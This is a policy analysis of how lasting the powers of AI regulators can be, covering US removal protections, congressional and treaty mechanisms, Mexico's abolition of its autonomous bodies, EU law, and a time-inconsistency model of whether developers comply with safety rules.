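An AI regulator that made rules, fined companies and sued them would almost certainly fall under the ruling against Slaughter, because Roberts classed those same activities as executive when he examined the FTC. The regulator would also lack the Federal Reserve's history. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents in later cases, and it is hard to think of an eighteenth-century body that inspected private technology outside the president's control.

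The regulator's lawyers could still argue for protection from dismissal. Roberts said the revolutionary Congress had printed so much money that it needed to give the task to an institution lenders would trust. A government that wants companies to believe its threats about dangerous models has a similar reason to give enforcement to someone else. Sotomayor also noted that the Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, so the power to punish companies does not by itself rule out protection. She asked why only monetary policy should benefit. The majority's answer depends on the Federal Reserve's descent from two early banks, and an AI regulator has no equivalent predecessor.

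Congress might be able to protect the leaders of a weaker body from dismissal without cause. The Court said that Congress may establish independent agencies to assist with its own functions, and it contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". An institute that tested frontier models and reported the results to Congress might therefore keep for-cause protection, provided it could not act on its findings. CAISI would not qualify while it remains inside the Department of Commerce. Congress might also protect the members of a specialist tribunal that heard developers' appeals against a halt, because the Court left the Tax Court's position undecided. In either case, the president could still dismiss the person who ordered the halt at will.

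### Votes needed to override a veto

Gorsuch worried that Congress might struggle to take back powers it had delegated. Many members may have voted to give independent commissions broad powers because they believed that no president would fully control them. If they now want the powers back, the president has a reason to veto the bill. Gorsuch called this a "ratchet effect" because Congress can delegate a power by simple majority but may need a veto-proof majority to retrieve it.

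Suppose Congress created an AI commission in 2027 with the power to halt releases. A later president dismisses the commissioners who resist him. Those who remain approve a model from a company he favours and halt a safer one from a company that has criticised him. Congress passes a bill to repeal the halting power, with support from both parties, but the president vetoes it because the power has become useful to him.

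Neither party could override a veto on its own in the Congress that sits from January 2027, because an override takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with three seats missing from the count, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate.

| | House | Senate |
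|---|---|---|
| Votes to override if every member votes | 290 of 435 | 67 of 100 |
| Democratic seats | At least 259 | 56 |
| Republican votes needed if every Democrat votes to override | At most 31 | 11 |

An override would be harder in the Senate, where Democrats would need a quarter of the Republicans, compared with fewer than one in five in the House. These Republicans would be voting against a president of their own party, although some might fear what a Democratic president would later do with the same power. Absences would slightly lower the number of votes needed, because an override requires two-thirds of the members voting.

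Gorsuch's argument assumes a president who wants to use the regulator. A president who dislikes AI regulation might sign a bill withdrawing the regulator's powers, and then Congress would need only ordinary majorities to pass it, although the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate. But that president might prefer to leave the statute in place and tell the commissioners not to enforce it. He would get lighter regulation and could still threaten to enforce the statute against any company that caused him trouble.

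The veto has the opposite effect on a power that is about to expire. In 1832 Congress passed a bill to extend the expiring charter of the Second Bank of the United States. President Jackson, who could not control the bank, vetoed the bill. After he won re-election that year, the bank had no prospect of surviving as a national institution. A sunset clause in an AI law could let a hostile president end the halting power in the same way. It could also help Congress, because a majority in either chamber could block the renewal of a power that the president had misused. Each chamber would have something close to the veto it lost in *Chadha*, though only on the expiry date.

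### What Congress can do short of repeal

The annual budget gives Congress similar leverage, and Gorsuch named it as the most important tool Congress still has. Most agencies need new money from Congress every year, so the president cannot keep a regulator fully funded by vetoing bills. The House can refuse to pass a bill that funds an AI regulator in full, and the president can veto one that cuts its budget. These bills usually cover many agencies, so either side may have to risk shutting down other parts of the government over a dispute about AI.

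Congress can give up some of this leverage if it wants a regulator to last. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders and other financial companies, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a limit set by statute. Congress therefore cannot cut off the bureau's funding simply by failing to pass a budget. To lower the limit, it must pass an Act, which the president can veto.

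The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel individual recent rules by joint resolution. For a limited time, the Senate can pass the resolution by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a later law authorises it. This makes cancellation more lasting than in Britain, where ministers can make a similar instrument again. Presidents rarely want to cancel rules made under their own administration, so Congress has mostly used the Act after a change of president. In 2017 Congress and Trump cancelled more than a dozen rules from the Obama years. The Act does not cover orders addressed to a particular company, so Congress could use it against a general testing rule for AI models but not against a halt imposed on one developer.

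The Senate can also refuse to confirm the president's nominees. From January 2027 the Democrats will have enough senators to reject anyone Trump nominates to lead a regulator, without needing the House's agreement. Rejecting a nominee will not remove the officials already in post. The Congressional Research Service explains how Congress could make rejection more effective with a quorum rule, which bars a commission from acting unless a minimum number of members take part. The Senate could then stop an AI commission from working by leaving its seats empty.

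The president could use the same rule to disable a five-member commission that needs four members to act. Dismissing two of them would stop it as thoroughly as the Senate could. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum in January 2025 when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox. A quorum rule would therefore restrain an AI regulator but also make it less durable, and it would give a company under investigation one more reason to ask the president for help.

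The research service also suggests requiring more than a simple majority of commissioners for important decisions. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, a four-vote rule would require at least one opposition member to agree to a halt. This would reassure developers who fear political punishment. But the service warns that such rules can make it harder for an agency to act quickly, or at all, which is a serious drawback for a regulator meant to stop a dangerous release. A president who dismissed both opposition members could also leave the commission without the votes to halt anything.

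Quorum and voting rules require legislation. Congress could more easily write them into the law that creates an AI regulator than add them later over a president's objection. The FRONTIER Act, which a House Democrat was reworking in November, is one bill that could include them.

### Withdrawal by the courts

Gorsuch did not expect Congress to solve the problem, and he wanted the courts to apply the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly. The first bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to anyone else, and the second requires clear statutory authority for any extraordinary regulatory power. Under these doctrines, judges can rule that an agency lacks a power it has been using, without the agreement of Congress or the president.

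No other justice joined his opinion, so this is a risk to an AI regulator rather than a certainty. The risk depends on how the statute is drafted. A statute that told a commission to halt any model it considered "unsafe" would be easy to challenge. Defining the covered developers, the dangerous capabilities and the evidence needed for a halt would give a court less reason to intervene. But that detail would also make the law go out of date sooner, and updating it would again require both chambers and the president.

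The ruling on dismissal may have put some existing powers in doubt. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Court did not decide whether the FTC's other powers can survive without the for-cause protection, or how the ruling affects the agency's past decisions. In earlier cases the Court struck out the protection and left the rest of the statute in place, and Roberts referred to that practice without applying it to the FTC. A company might still argue that Congress would never have granted the powers to an agency under the president's control. When creating an AI regulator, Congress could largely prevent this argument by stating what happens to the regulator's powers if a court strikes out any protection for its members.

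### Whether distance from the president means dependence on Congress

Roberts disagreed that the ruling would deprive Americans of neutral, expert regulators. He argued that agencies with for-cause protection had never been free of politics, and that the protection often produced only "increased subservience to congressional direction". If he is right, losing that protection matters less to an AI regulator's credibility than it first appears, because the regulator would have answered to politicians anyway.

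Roberts offered little evidence about how protected agencies had behaved. He quoted a 2009 opinion that only some of the justices had joined and a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, then a law professor, which said that distance from the president tends to increase Congress's authority. Kagan is now a justice, and she joined the dissent. Her claim is plausible because a commission that the president cannot dismiss still needs money from Congress every year, and its members have to defend their decisions at hearings.

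But the FTC also responded to presidents while its protection lasted. Sotomayor pointed out that they chose its chair and could influence it through the White House budget office, and that its priorities shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations. The Federal Reserve is another problem for Roberts's claim, because its governors have for-cause protection but Congress does not control its budget. The dependence he described seems to come mainly from an agency's need for money each year, and Congress can remove that need by funding the agency differently.

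An AI commission whose members the president could dismiss would still need appropriations from Congress and Senate approval of its nominees, but it would also answer to the president. To change the course of a commission whose members were protected from dismissal, members of Congress would have to assemble a majority or at least win over the committees that control its money. Without that protection, the president could change its course by dismissing three of the five commissioners.

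## Powers fixed by a constitution or a treaty

Quorum rules and separate funding might protect an American AI commission for some years, but a later Congress could repeal the statutes that established them. A country that wants longer-lasting protection can entrench the regulator's powers in its constitution or in a treaty. Entrenchment protects a regulator by adding what political scientists call veto players, the people or bodies that must consent to a legal change.

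In many countries, courts can also enforce entrenched powers. Suppose a constitution said that an AI regulator may halt the release of any dangerous model, and a new government passed an ordinary law exempting models that anyone can download. The regulator could ask the constitutional court to strike down the exemption, and the government would then have to amend the constitution or drop the exemption. Mexico's competition commission won a roughly similar case. In 2020 the energy ministry adopted a policy that favoured the state electricity company over private wind and solar plants. The commission, whose autonomy the constitution guaranteed, took the ministry to the Supreme Court. The court struck down much of the policy in February 2021, but the commission ceased to exist less than five years later.

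### Central banks with and without entrenchment

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro, has about the strongest legal protection of any regulator-like body. Article 130 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* forbids the bank to seek or take instructions from EU institutions, national governments or anyone else. The governments also undertake not to try to influence the people who run it. The ECB's *Independence* notes that the bank's Statute, a protocol to the treaties, lays down its independence too. The European Parliament and the Council can amend some technical articles of the Statute by ordinary EU law, but not the article on independence.

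Only a treaty change ratified by every member state could remove that protection, and even uncontroversial changes take a long time. In March 2011 EU leaders agreed to add two sentences to the treaty so that euro countries could set up a rescue fund. The change took effect in May 2013.

The EU's Court of Justice can also protect individual central bankers. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office barred the governor of the country's central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, from doing his job while it investigated him for bribery. National governors sit on the ECB's main decision-making body, and the Statute allows a state to remove a governor only for serious misconduct or if he no longer meets the conditions for the post. In 2019 the Court annulled the ban because Latvia had not given it enough evidence of misconduct.

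The US Federal Reserve rests instead on an Act of 1913, which Congress can amend like any other. In 2010, after the Federal Reserve had rescued individual companies during the financial crisis, Congress limited its emergency loans to programmes open to many borrowers and required the treasury secretary's approval. The ruling in Lisa Cook's case protects governors from dismissal without cause, but only while Congress leaves the words "for cause" in the Act.

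An Act of 1998 gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, but it also lets the Treasury give the Bank binding directions on monetary policy, by order, in "extreme economic circumstances". The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. No government has used this power.

The lack of entrenchment does not seem to have hurt either bank much. Investors began to expect lower British inflation in 1997 as soon as the government announced the Bank's independence, before Parliament had passed the Act. The ECB's treaty status may owe as much to necessity as to a wish for stronger protection, because several countries were creating one central bank together and no national parliament could have done that by statute.

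### How Mexico dissolved its entrenched regulators

In 2013 Mexico wrote its competition commission and its telecommunications regulator into the constitution as autonomous bodies. Abolishing them then required two-thirds of the votes in both chambers of Congress and approval by a majority of state legislatures. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador said in early 2021 that he wanted to dissolve the country's autonomous bodies, but his coalition did not have two-thirds of both chambers.

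Politicians weakened these bodies in the meantime, despite their constitutional protection. The transparency institute, which could order the government to release documents, needed five of its seven commissioners to hold a meeting. By April 2023 it had only four, because the president had rejected two nominees and the Senate had not filled the empty seats. The institute could not decide cases for almost five months, until the Supreme Court allowed it to meet with four.

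López Obrador sent Congress a constitutional amendment in February 2024. His coalition won a large victory that June, and his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, took up the plan. According to PYMNTS's *Mexican Lawmakers Advance Controversial Plan to Dissolve Independent Oversight Bodies*, the lower house approved the general text by 347 votes to 128, when the coalition was still one vote short of two-thirds in the Senate. The coalition gained the missing vote, and the Senate passed the amendment by 86 to 42. The amendment needed approval from 17 state legislatures, and 21 had approved it by the time the lower house declared it adopted, according to the Cámara de Diputados' *Diputados dan último golpe a Inai, IFT, Cofece...; turnan reforma al Ejecutivo* (2024). Sheinbaum published the decree on 20 December, a month after the first vote.

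The courts could not intervene this time. That October, Congress and the states had amended the constitution to bar legal challenges to constitutional amendments.

The decree, *Decreto por el que se reforman, adicionan y derogan diversas disposiciones* (Diario Oficial de la Federación, 2024), gave the federal executive the powers to regulate energy, break up monopolies and supervise telecommunications. Most of the old bodies would close once Congress had passed the laws needed to replace them. The commissioners of the transparency institute and the two energy regulators would leave at that point, even if their terms had not ended, but those bodies' past decisions would stay valid. Mondaq's *Constitutional Reform on Organizational Simplification* reports that the work of the council that evaluated social policy went to the national statistics institute, which is itself autonomous, rather than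 to a ministry.

Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, the USMCA, requires each country to maintain a competition authority and to keep its telecommunications regulator independent of the companies it regulates. A November 2024 news story, *Mexico amends plan to eliminate telecom regulator IFT*, reported that the lower house was adjusting the details of the reform to comply. The National Law Review's *Mexico Proposes Overhaul of Competition Authority in Constitutional Amendment* (2024) describes a successor to the competition commission with its own legal personality, its own assets and technical independence. But the USMCA does not require a competition authority to be independent of the president. The treaty therefore probably helped to preserve separate regulators and did little to keep them independent of the government.

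Entrenchment delayed the abolition by nearly four years but gave almost no protection once one coalition controlled Congress and most of the states. The political scientist George Tsebelis, who developed the theory of veto players, argued that a veto player adds no obstacle if it wants the same thing as another. Mexico's two chambers and 21 state legislatures behaved much like a single veto player. Even if Britain's Parliament found a way to bind itself to a two-thirds rule, the rule could be similarly fragile, because the voting system gives large majorities to parties with modest support. In 2024 Labour won 63 per cent of Commons seats with 34 per cent of the vote.

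### EU law above a national parliament

An intermediate layer of law, between a national statute and a treaty, exists mainly in the EU. The European Parliament and the Council can pass a law that requires every member state to have an independent regulator. A national parliament cannot repeal that law, national courts must set aside domestic rules that conflict with it, and the Commission can take a state that breaches it to the Court of Justice.

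EU law required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Hungary adopted a new constitution and, from January 2012, replaced the office of its data protection commissioner, András Jóri, with a new authority. This cut short his six-year term, which was due to run until September 2014. In *Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a state may reorganise its regulators but held that it must let the person in office finish the term. The Court reasoned that the threat of early removal could otherwise lead a regulator into "prior compliance" with politicians' wishes.

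The ruling came in April 2014, more than two years after Jóri had left and less than six months before his term would have ended. The new authority stayed in place. EU law had prevailed over a decision Hungary made at the constitutional level, but too late to help Jóri.

*Commission v Germany* (C-718/18) went further, because it limited what elected politicians could decide for a regulator. EU directives of 2009 required national energy regulators to set or approve the methods for calculating what companies pay to use electricity and gas networks. German law let the federal government set much of the method in ordinances binding on the regulator. Germany argued that such important choices belonged to institutions accountable to voters. In 2021 the Court ruled against Germany, holding that the regulator had to be independent of political bodies, including legislatures and governments. Germany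 gave its regulator these decisions at the end of 2023.

The AI Act also requires member states to have national regulators, which under Article 70 must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Member states must give them enough money, staff and technical resources, and report to the Commission on these resources every two years. A national parliament therefore cannot abolish its AI regulator without giving the job to another body.

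Article 70 probably protects the people in charge much less than the EU's data protection regulation does, because it lacks that regulation's requirement of "complete independence", its minimum term and its limits on the grounds for dismissal. The legislators could have required more, since another article of the AI Act applies data protection standards of independence to the authorities that supervise high-risk AI in areas such as policing and migration. If a government dismissed the head of its ordinary AI regulator early, the Court might still find that the threat of dismissal made impartial work impossible, but the argument would be harder to make than Jóri's.

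These national regulators matter little for the largest general-purpose models, because the Commission supervises the companies that provide them. The UK gave up the protection of EU law when it left the EU and Parliament repealed the 1972 Act that gave EU law effect in Britain. Under that Act, British courts could set aside an Act of Parliament that conflicted with EU law, and in 1990 they did so for an Act that kept Spanish-owned boats out of the British fishing fleet.

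### Joining and leaving a treaty

A treaty begins to protect a regulator only once it binds the state, which happens when the state has ratified it and it has entered into force. A government signs the treaty first, which shows support but does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must still avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. In Britain, ministers must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, and the Commons can keep blocking ratification by repeatedly voting against it.

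The state then has to put its promise into domestic law. In Britain a treaty alone gives a regulator no power over a company, so Parliament would need to pass an Act to let the regulator halt a model. Parliament could repeal that Act while the treaty remained in force. Britain would then be in breach of the treaty, but British courts would apply the repeal.

Most treaties on dangerous technologies also let a state leave, usually at short notice.

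| Treaty | Notice | What the departing state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (nuclear weapons) | Three months | Tell the other parties and the UN Security Council which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same, and also notify the treaty organisation's Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Three months, then until the first day of the next month | Notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe, without giving a reason |

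North Korea showed how little a treaty's notice period can achieve. In March 1993 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it said it was leaving and needed to wait only one more day. Other governments disputed that claim, but nobody could make North Korea stay.

For an AI regulator, three months would be enough time for other countries to object, for companies to change their plans, and perhaps for a government to reconsider. But developing a frontier model takes much longer, so a developer planning two years ahead could not count on a treaty that its government might leave within three months.

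Leaving a treaty may be even easier than joining one, because a government does not always need its legislature's consent. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that ministers needed an Act of Parliament before starting the process of leaving the EU, because leaving would change domestic law and remove people's rights. Withdrawing from an AI treaty might not change any British statute, in which case ministers could probably do it without Parliament's consent.

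### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The only binding treaty devoted to AI is a convention that the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention is meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy* listed 21 signatories, including the US and the UK, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. That ratification does not count toward the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. None of the EU's member states had signed separately, so the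 three will probably have to come from the 15 other European signatories.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) gives some reasons for the delay. Ratification can require a vote in parliament, negotiations between ministries and new domestic laws. Governments may also be wary of the conference of the parties, which would interpret the convention and monitor how states apply it. They can already claim credit for supporting the convention without ratifying it. Portfolio cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty that is binding in form but has so far served mainly as a signal.

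If the convention enters into force, Article 26 will require each party to have at least one body that oversees compliance. These bodies must work "independently and impartially" and have the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". A parliament that abolished its only oversight body without naming another would breach the article, and one that cut the body's budget to almost nothing might too. But the convention does not specify which powers are necessary, so a parliament could take away the power to halt a model and argue that fines and inspections were enough.

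The convention requires parties to resolve disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. No court would settle that argument between states, and the conference can only make recommendations.

The convention also leaves out much of what a frontier safety regulator would do. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect national security (Council of Europe, 2024). It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Many of the worst accidents that safety researchers worry about could happen before a system is available. States must apply the full convention to their own public authorities, but for private companies they may choose other "appropriate measures". The EU declared that it would meet its obligations for companies through the AI Act, so the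 convention gives it a second reason to keep the Act but adds little to what the Act requires.

Amending the convention would require approval by the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every party, but any party can leave by sending a letter. A government that disliked Article 26 would therefore have little reason to negotiate a change, unless it valued the rest of the convention or feared the embarrassment of leaving.

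### American statutes that override treaties

The US Constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes the supreme law of the land. Courts treat the two as equal in rank, so when they conflict, the later one prevails. A treaty therefore cannot protect a regulator from Congress the way Article 130 protects the ECB.

Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had lived in San Francisco for 12 years, lost his right to return to the United States under this rule. Before visiting China in 1887, he obtained a certificate that entitled him to return, under laws that carried out a treaty between the United States and China. In October 1888, while he was on the ship back, Congress cancelled all such certificates. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the Act contradicted treaties with China but upheld it.

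Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another country, and the inspected state has no general right to refuse. The US joined in 1997. The next year, Congress passed an implementing law that allows the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. If the US joined an AI treaty with international inspectors, Congress could add a similar exception for the data centres of American developers.

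US courts try to avoid such conflicts by reading an ambiguous statute in a way that fits the country's treaties, so Congress has to be clear if it wants to override one. A US court would apply a clear statute even though the international obligation survives and other countries may retaliate or demand compensation.

The United States can set aside a treaty much more easily than it can enter one. The president needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting to ratify a treaty, but Congress can override it with an ordinary law. The president can probably also withdraw alone. Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan this way, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide a challenge by members of Congress. In 2023 Congress passed a law barring the president from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an Act of Congress. It could do the same for an AI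 treaty, though no court has ruled on whether such a law is valid.

### What entrenchment costs

The EU treaties protect the ECB, but they also make it difficult to create other bodies like it. Under the *Meroni* doctrine, the EU's institutions may not give wide discretion to an agency that the treaties do not mention. The doctrine comes from a 1958 case in which Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill for a levy that kept down the price of imported scrap. The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two other bodies run the levy scheme. The Court of Justice held that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks, which courts could check against objective criteria, but not choices that amounted to making economic policy.

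The Court has since allowed agencies somewhat more room. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's financial markets agency to ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. The agency could act only if there was a threat to markets or financial stability and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. Each ban expired after at most three months unless the agency renewed it. The Court considered these limits precise enough.

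An EU agency for AI, separate from the Commission, could probably receive a power to halt models on similar terms. The law would have to list the dangerous capabilities, the evidence required and the length of the halt. A broader power to stop any model that the agency judged too risky for society would be open to challenge. Lawmakers may need to change the treaties to give such a power to a body outside the Commission. The AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission, but that also means it lacks formal independence.

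Entrenchment also makes mistakes harder to correct. In 1992 EU governments attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that set a reference value for public debt at 60 per cent of a country's annual output, close to the average at the time. Debt in the euro area has exceeded 80 per cent in most years since 2010, but the reference value has not changed, because replacing the protocol requires unanimity. Governments have instead rewritten the ordinary laws on how quickly a country must reduce its debt.

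A number in an AI treaty would go out of date much faster. If states had put the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a treaty with the amendment rule of the Council of Europe's convention, a single party could block any change to it for decades, however outdated it became.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how drafters can reduce this problem. Its main obligations are hard to amend, but its lists of chemicals are in an annex that states can change more easily. If the treaty's Executive Council recommends a change and no state objects within 90 days, the change takes effect. If a state objects, the full conference of states decides. After the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, states used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to the lists. They agreed in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. An AI treaty could similarly entrench the regulator's power to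 halt models and leave the technical thresholds in an annex. A country that wanted to weaken the regulator could then try to do so through the annex, so states would have to decide how much an annex may change.

### From executive decision to treaty

These legal bases can be roughly ranked by whose consent is needed to undo them, but those ranked higher do not always take longer to undo. Mexico's coalition amended the constitution in a month, while the EU took almost eight months to amend an ordinary regulation with the Commission's support. Once the AI convention is in force, a state could leave it in less time than the EU needed for that amendment.

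Britain has no entrenched constitution and has left the EU, so the strongest protection it could add to an Act of Parliament is a treaty that obliges it to keep an AI regulator.

| Legal basis | Example | Whose consent undoes it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive decision | The UK's AISI, the US's CAISI | The minister or president | As little as a day |
| UK statute | Bank of England's control of interest rates | Both Houses, or the Commons alone after the Lords' delay | Days to more than a year |
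| US statute | Federal Reserve | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Usually months or years |
| EU regulation or directive | AI Office's enforcement powers; independence of national data regulators | The Commission, the Parliament and the Council | Almost eight months for the 2026 omnibus; often longer |
| National constitution | Mexico's competition commission | Two-thirds of both chambers and most state legislatures | One month from the first vote; almost four years from the first announcement |
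| Treaty, if one state leaves | AI convention, once in force | That state's government, and sometimes its legislature | Three to four months |
| Treaty, if the parties amend it | AI convention, once in force | The Committee of Ministers and every party | No limit; probably years |
| EU treaties | European Central Bank | All 27 member states | About two years for a two-sentence change |

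## Why the possibility of withdrawal changes what a regulator's word is worth

A developer deciding how much to spend on safety needs a rough estimate of the chance that the regulator will have lost a power by the time the developer's AI model is ready, but doesn't need to know which route the legislature might use to withdraw it. Both the power's legal basis and the legislature's reasons for wanting it back affect that chance, and those reasons can grow stronger after the developer has made its decision.

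### Promises that governments later prefer to break

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A policy is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to promise now but not the best one to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), work that eventually earned them a Nobel Prize (Money and Banking, *Time Consistency*).

One of their examples is a flood plain. A government does not want anyone to build houses there, so it announces that it will never pay for dams. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses are standing, the government will prefer paying for dams to letting the houses flood, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided both expenses.

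The government in this example is neither short-sighted nor divided. Kydland and Prescott assume that policymakers have fixed, agreed aims and consider the whole future each time they decide. They show the difficulty with two periods. People choose their behaviour x₁ in the first period, partly by guessing the policy π₂ that the government will choose in the second. The best plan for society, whose welfare is S, takes account of this term:

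(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The first factor is how much people change their early behaviour when they expect a different later policy. The bracket is how much that early behaviour matters to society, directly and through its effect on what people do later. When a government chooses its policy in the second period, it leaves out the whole term because the early behaviour has already happened. The policy it promised and the policy it later chooses match only if the first factor or the bracket is zero.

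For AI safety, neither factor is likely to be zero. Suppose a legislature passes a law in 2027 and promises strict enforcement from 2031, hoping that developers will start investing in safety at once. By 2031, a large developer has spent almost nothing on safety. A fine cannot change what the developer did in 2027. It might also lead to job losses, and legislators may fear that a rival country will take the lead in AI while their own company is in court. They might therefore prefer to break the promise, even if they meant it when they made it.

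Legislators are probably less tempted to withdraw a power to halt a release than a power to fine. A fine punishes past behaviour, but a halt can still prevent a disaster, so they have a reason to want the power when the time comes to use it. But a halt may cost far more than a fine, especially if hospitals and banks already depend on the product.

Governments do not always give in to this kind of temptation. Kydland and Prescott also discuss patents. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everyone copy it, but few people would seriously propose cancelling the patent at that point, because nobody would then expect a reward for the next invention. A legislature could reason the same way about the next generation of AI models, but it would have to care more about how later developers behave than about the company it is dealing with now.

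### The developer's calculation

A simple formula shows how much the chance of withdrawal matters. A developer can spend c on safety now or risk a fine of F later. Let q be the chance that the regulator catches a developer that did not spend the money, and p the chance that the legislature withdraws the power before the regulator can enforce it. A developer that cares only about money complies if

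c < (1 − p) × q × F

Suppose that complying with a safety rule costs a developer $40 million, the chance of being caught breaking it is 50 per cent and the fine is $100 million. If withdrawal were impossible, the developer would expect to lose $50 million by not complying, so it would spend the $40 million. If withdrawal is possible, the developer still complies as long as the chance of withdrawal, p, is below 20 per cent. Above that, the expected fine falls below $40 million and the developer takes the risk.

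A small yearly risk of withdrawal adds up when enforcement is years away. If the chance of withdrawal is 5 per cent a year and enforcement is four years off, the power survives with probability 0.95⁴. The chance of withdrawal before enforcement, p, is then about 18.5 per cent, and the developer complies. At 6 per cent a year, p rises to about 21.9 per cent and the developer no longer complies.

| Years until enforcement | Highest yearly risk of withdrawal at which the developer complies |
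|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 5.4% |
| 8 | 2.7% |

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured p for an AI regulator. The decision is so sensitive here because $40 million is close to the expected fine. With a fine of $600 million, the developer would comply unless it thought withdrawal was more than 86 per cent likely. A company with sales of $20 billion could face a fine that large under the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover. But a regulator may rarely impose the maximum, and serious safety work on a frontier model could cost much more than $40 million.

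The formula also omits other reasons a developer may have to be careful, such as fear of lawsuits or of losing customers after an accident, or its managers' desire for a safe product. If the developer expects safety work to prevent $15 million in losses from lawsuits and lost customers, the net cost of that work drops to $25 million and the developer complies at any p below 50 per cent. The threat of withdrawal therefore matters most for precautions that protect the public but bring the developer little benefit.

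Repeal is only one of the events that p covers. In Britain, repeal would remove the fine only if Parliament also cancelled existing penalties or acted before the duty took effect. The developer would also avoid the fine if a funding cut left nobody to bring the case, or if a president told commissioners to drop it.

### The legislature's calculation

The developer has to estimate p by guessing what legislators will do. A legislature withdraws a power when its gain from doing so, G, exceeds its loss, K. The gain includes expected growth, jobs and the gratitude of companies. The loss is partly political, such as angry voters, and partly procedural, such as parliamentary time and the concessions needed to win over everyone whose consent the law requires.

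Suppose, for illustration, that G in any year is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 on some scale of political value, and that K is 95. The yearly risk of withdrawal is then 5 per cent. Lobbying raises G, for example when companies persuade legislators that a rule will send jobs abroad. If lobbying adds one point to each year's G, the risk rises to 6 per cent, and the developer in the earlier example stops spending on safety.

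Veto players, the bodies that must agree to a withdrawal, raise K. If there are three, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of agreeing in a given year, the yearly risk of withdrawal is 2.7 per cent. If one party controls all three, they may all agree in the same years, as Mexico's legislatures did, and the risk could be as high as 30 per cent.

Developers' expectations can also make withdrawal more or less likely. In the flood plain example, the government builds dams because many people have built houses. Similarly, if most developers ignore a safety rule, enforcing it threatens the whole industry, and legislators gain more by withdrawing the power. If most developers comply, there are few companies to fine. Those that have already paid for safety might even oppose withdrawal, because it would help rivals that had not.

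Suppose the yearly risk of withdrawal is 2 per cent if most developers comply and 8 per cent if most do not. Over four years, the risk is about 8 per cent in the first case and 28 per cent in the second. Developers' expectations about withdrawal would then be self-fulfilling, so the same law could work well in one country and fail in another. A regulator's early cases may matter more than their size suggests because they shape those expectations.

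### Majone's agents and trustees

A legislature that knows it will be tempted to change its policy later can try to give the decision to someone else. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) argues that this is probably the main reason governments now delegate to independent bodies. A majority cannot bind the next majority, so its policies lack credibility, and delegation can help to supply it. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thought other explanations, such as politicians' lack of expertise or wish to avoid blame, had some merit but could not explain why delegation had been rare in Europe and then became popular.

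Majone later distinguished between agents and trustees, as Thatcher and Stone Sweet (2002) explain in *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions*. An agent carries out the wishes of the politicians who appointed it, and they can correct it when it strays. A trustee receives broad authority more or less permanently and governs in the politicians' place, and sometimes governs the politicians themselves. Thatcher and Stone Sweet measure the difference by a "zone of discretion", the powers a body has received minus the controls politicians keep over it. They admit that nobody has settled how large this zone must be before an agent becomes a trustee.

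The European Commission is a trustee for some tasks and closer to an agent for others. Its authority to enforce competition rules comes from the EU treaties, and politicians can reverse its decisions only by changing the treaties. When it applies ordinary EU legislation, the Parliament and the Council can amend the law. The AI Act is ordinary legislation, so by this test the AI Office's work on general-purpose models is closer to an agent's. However, only the Commission can propose amendments, which gives it more protection than most agents have.

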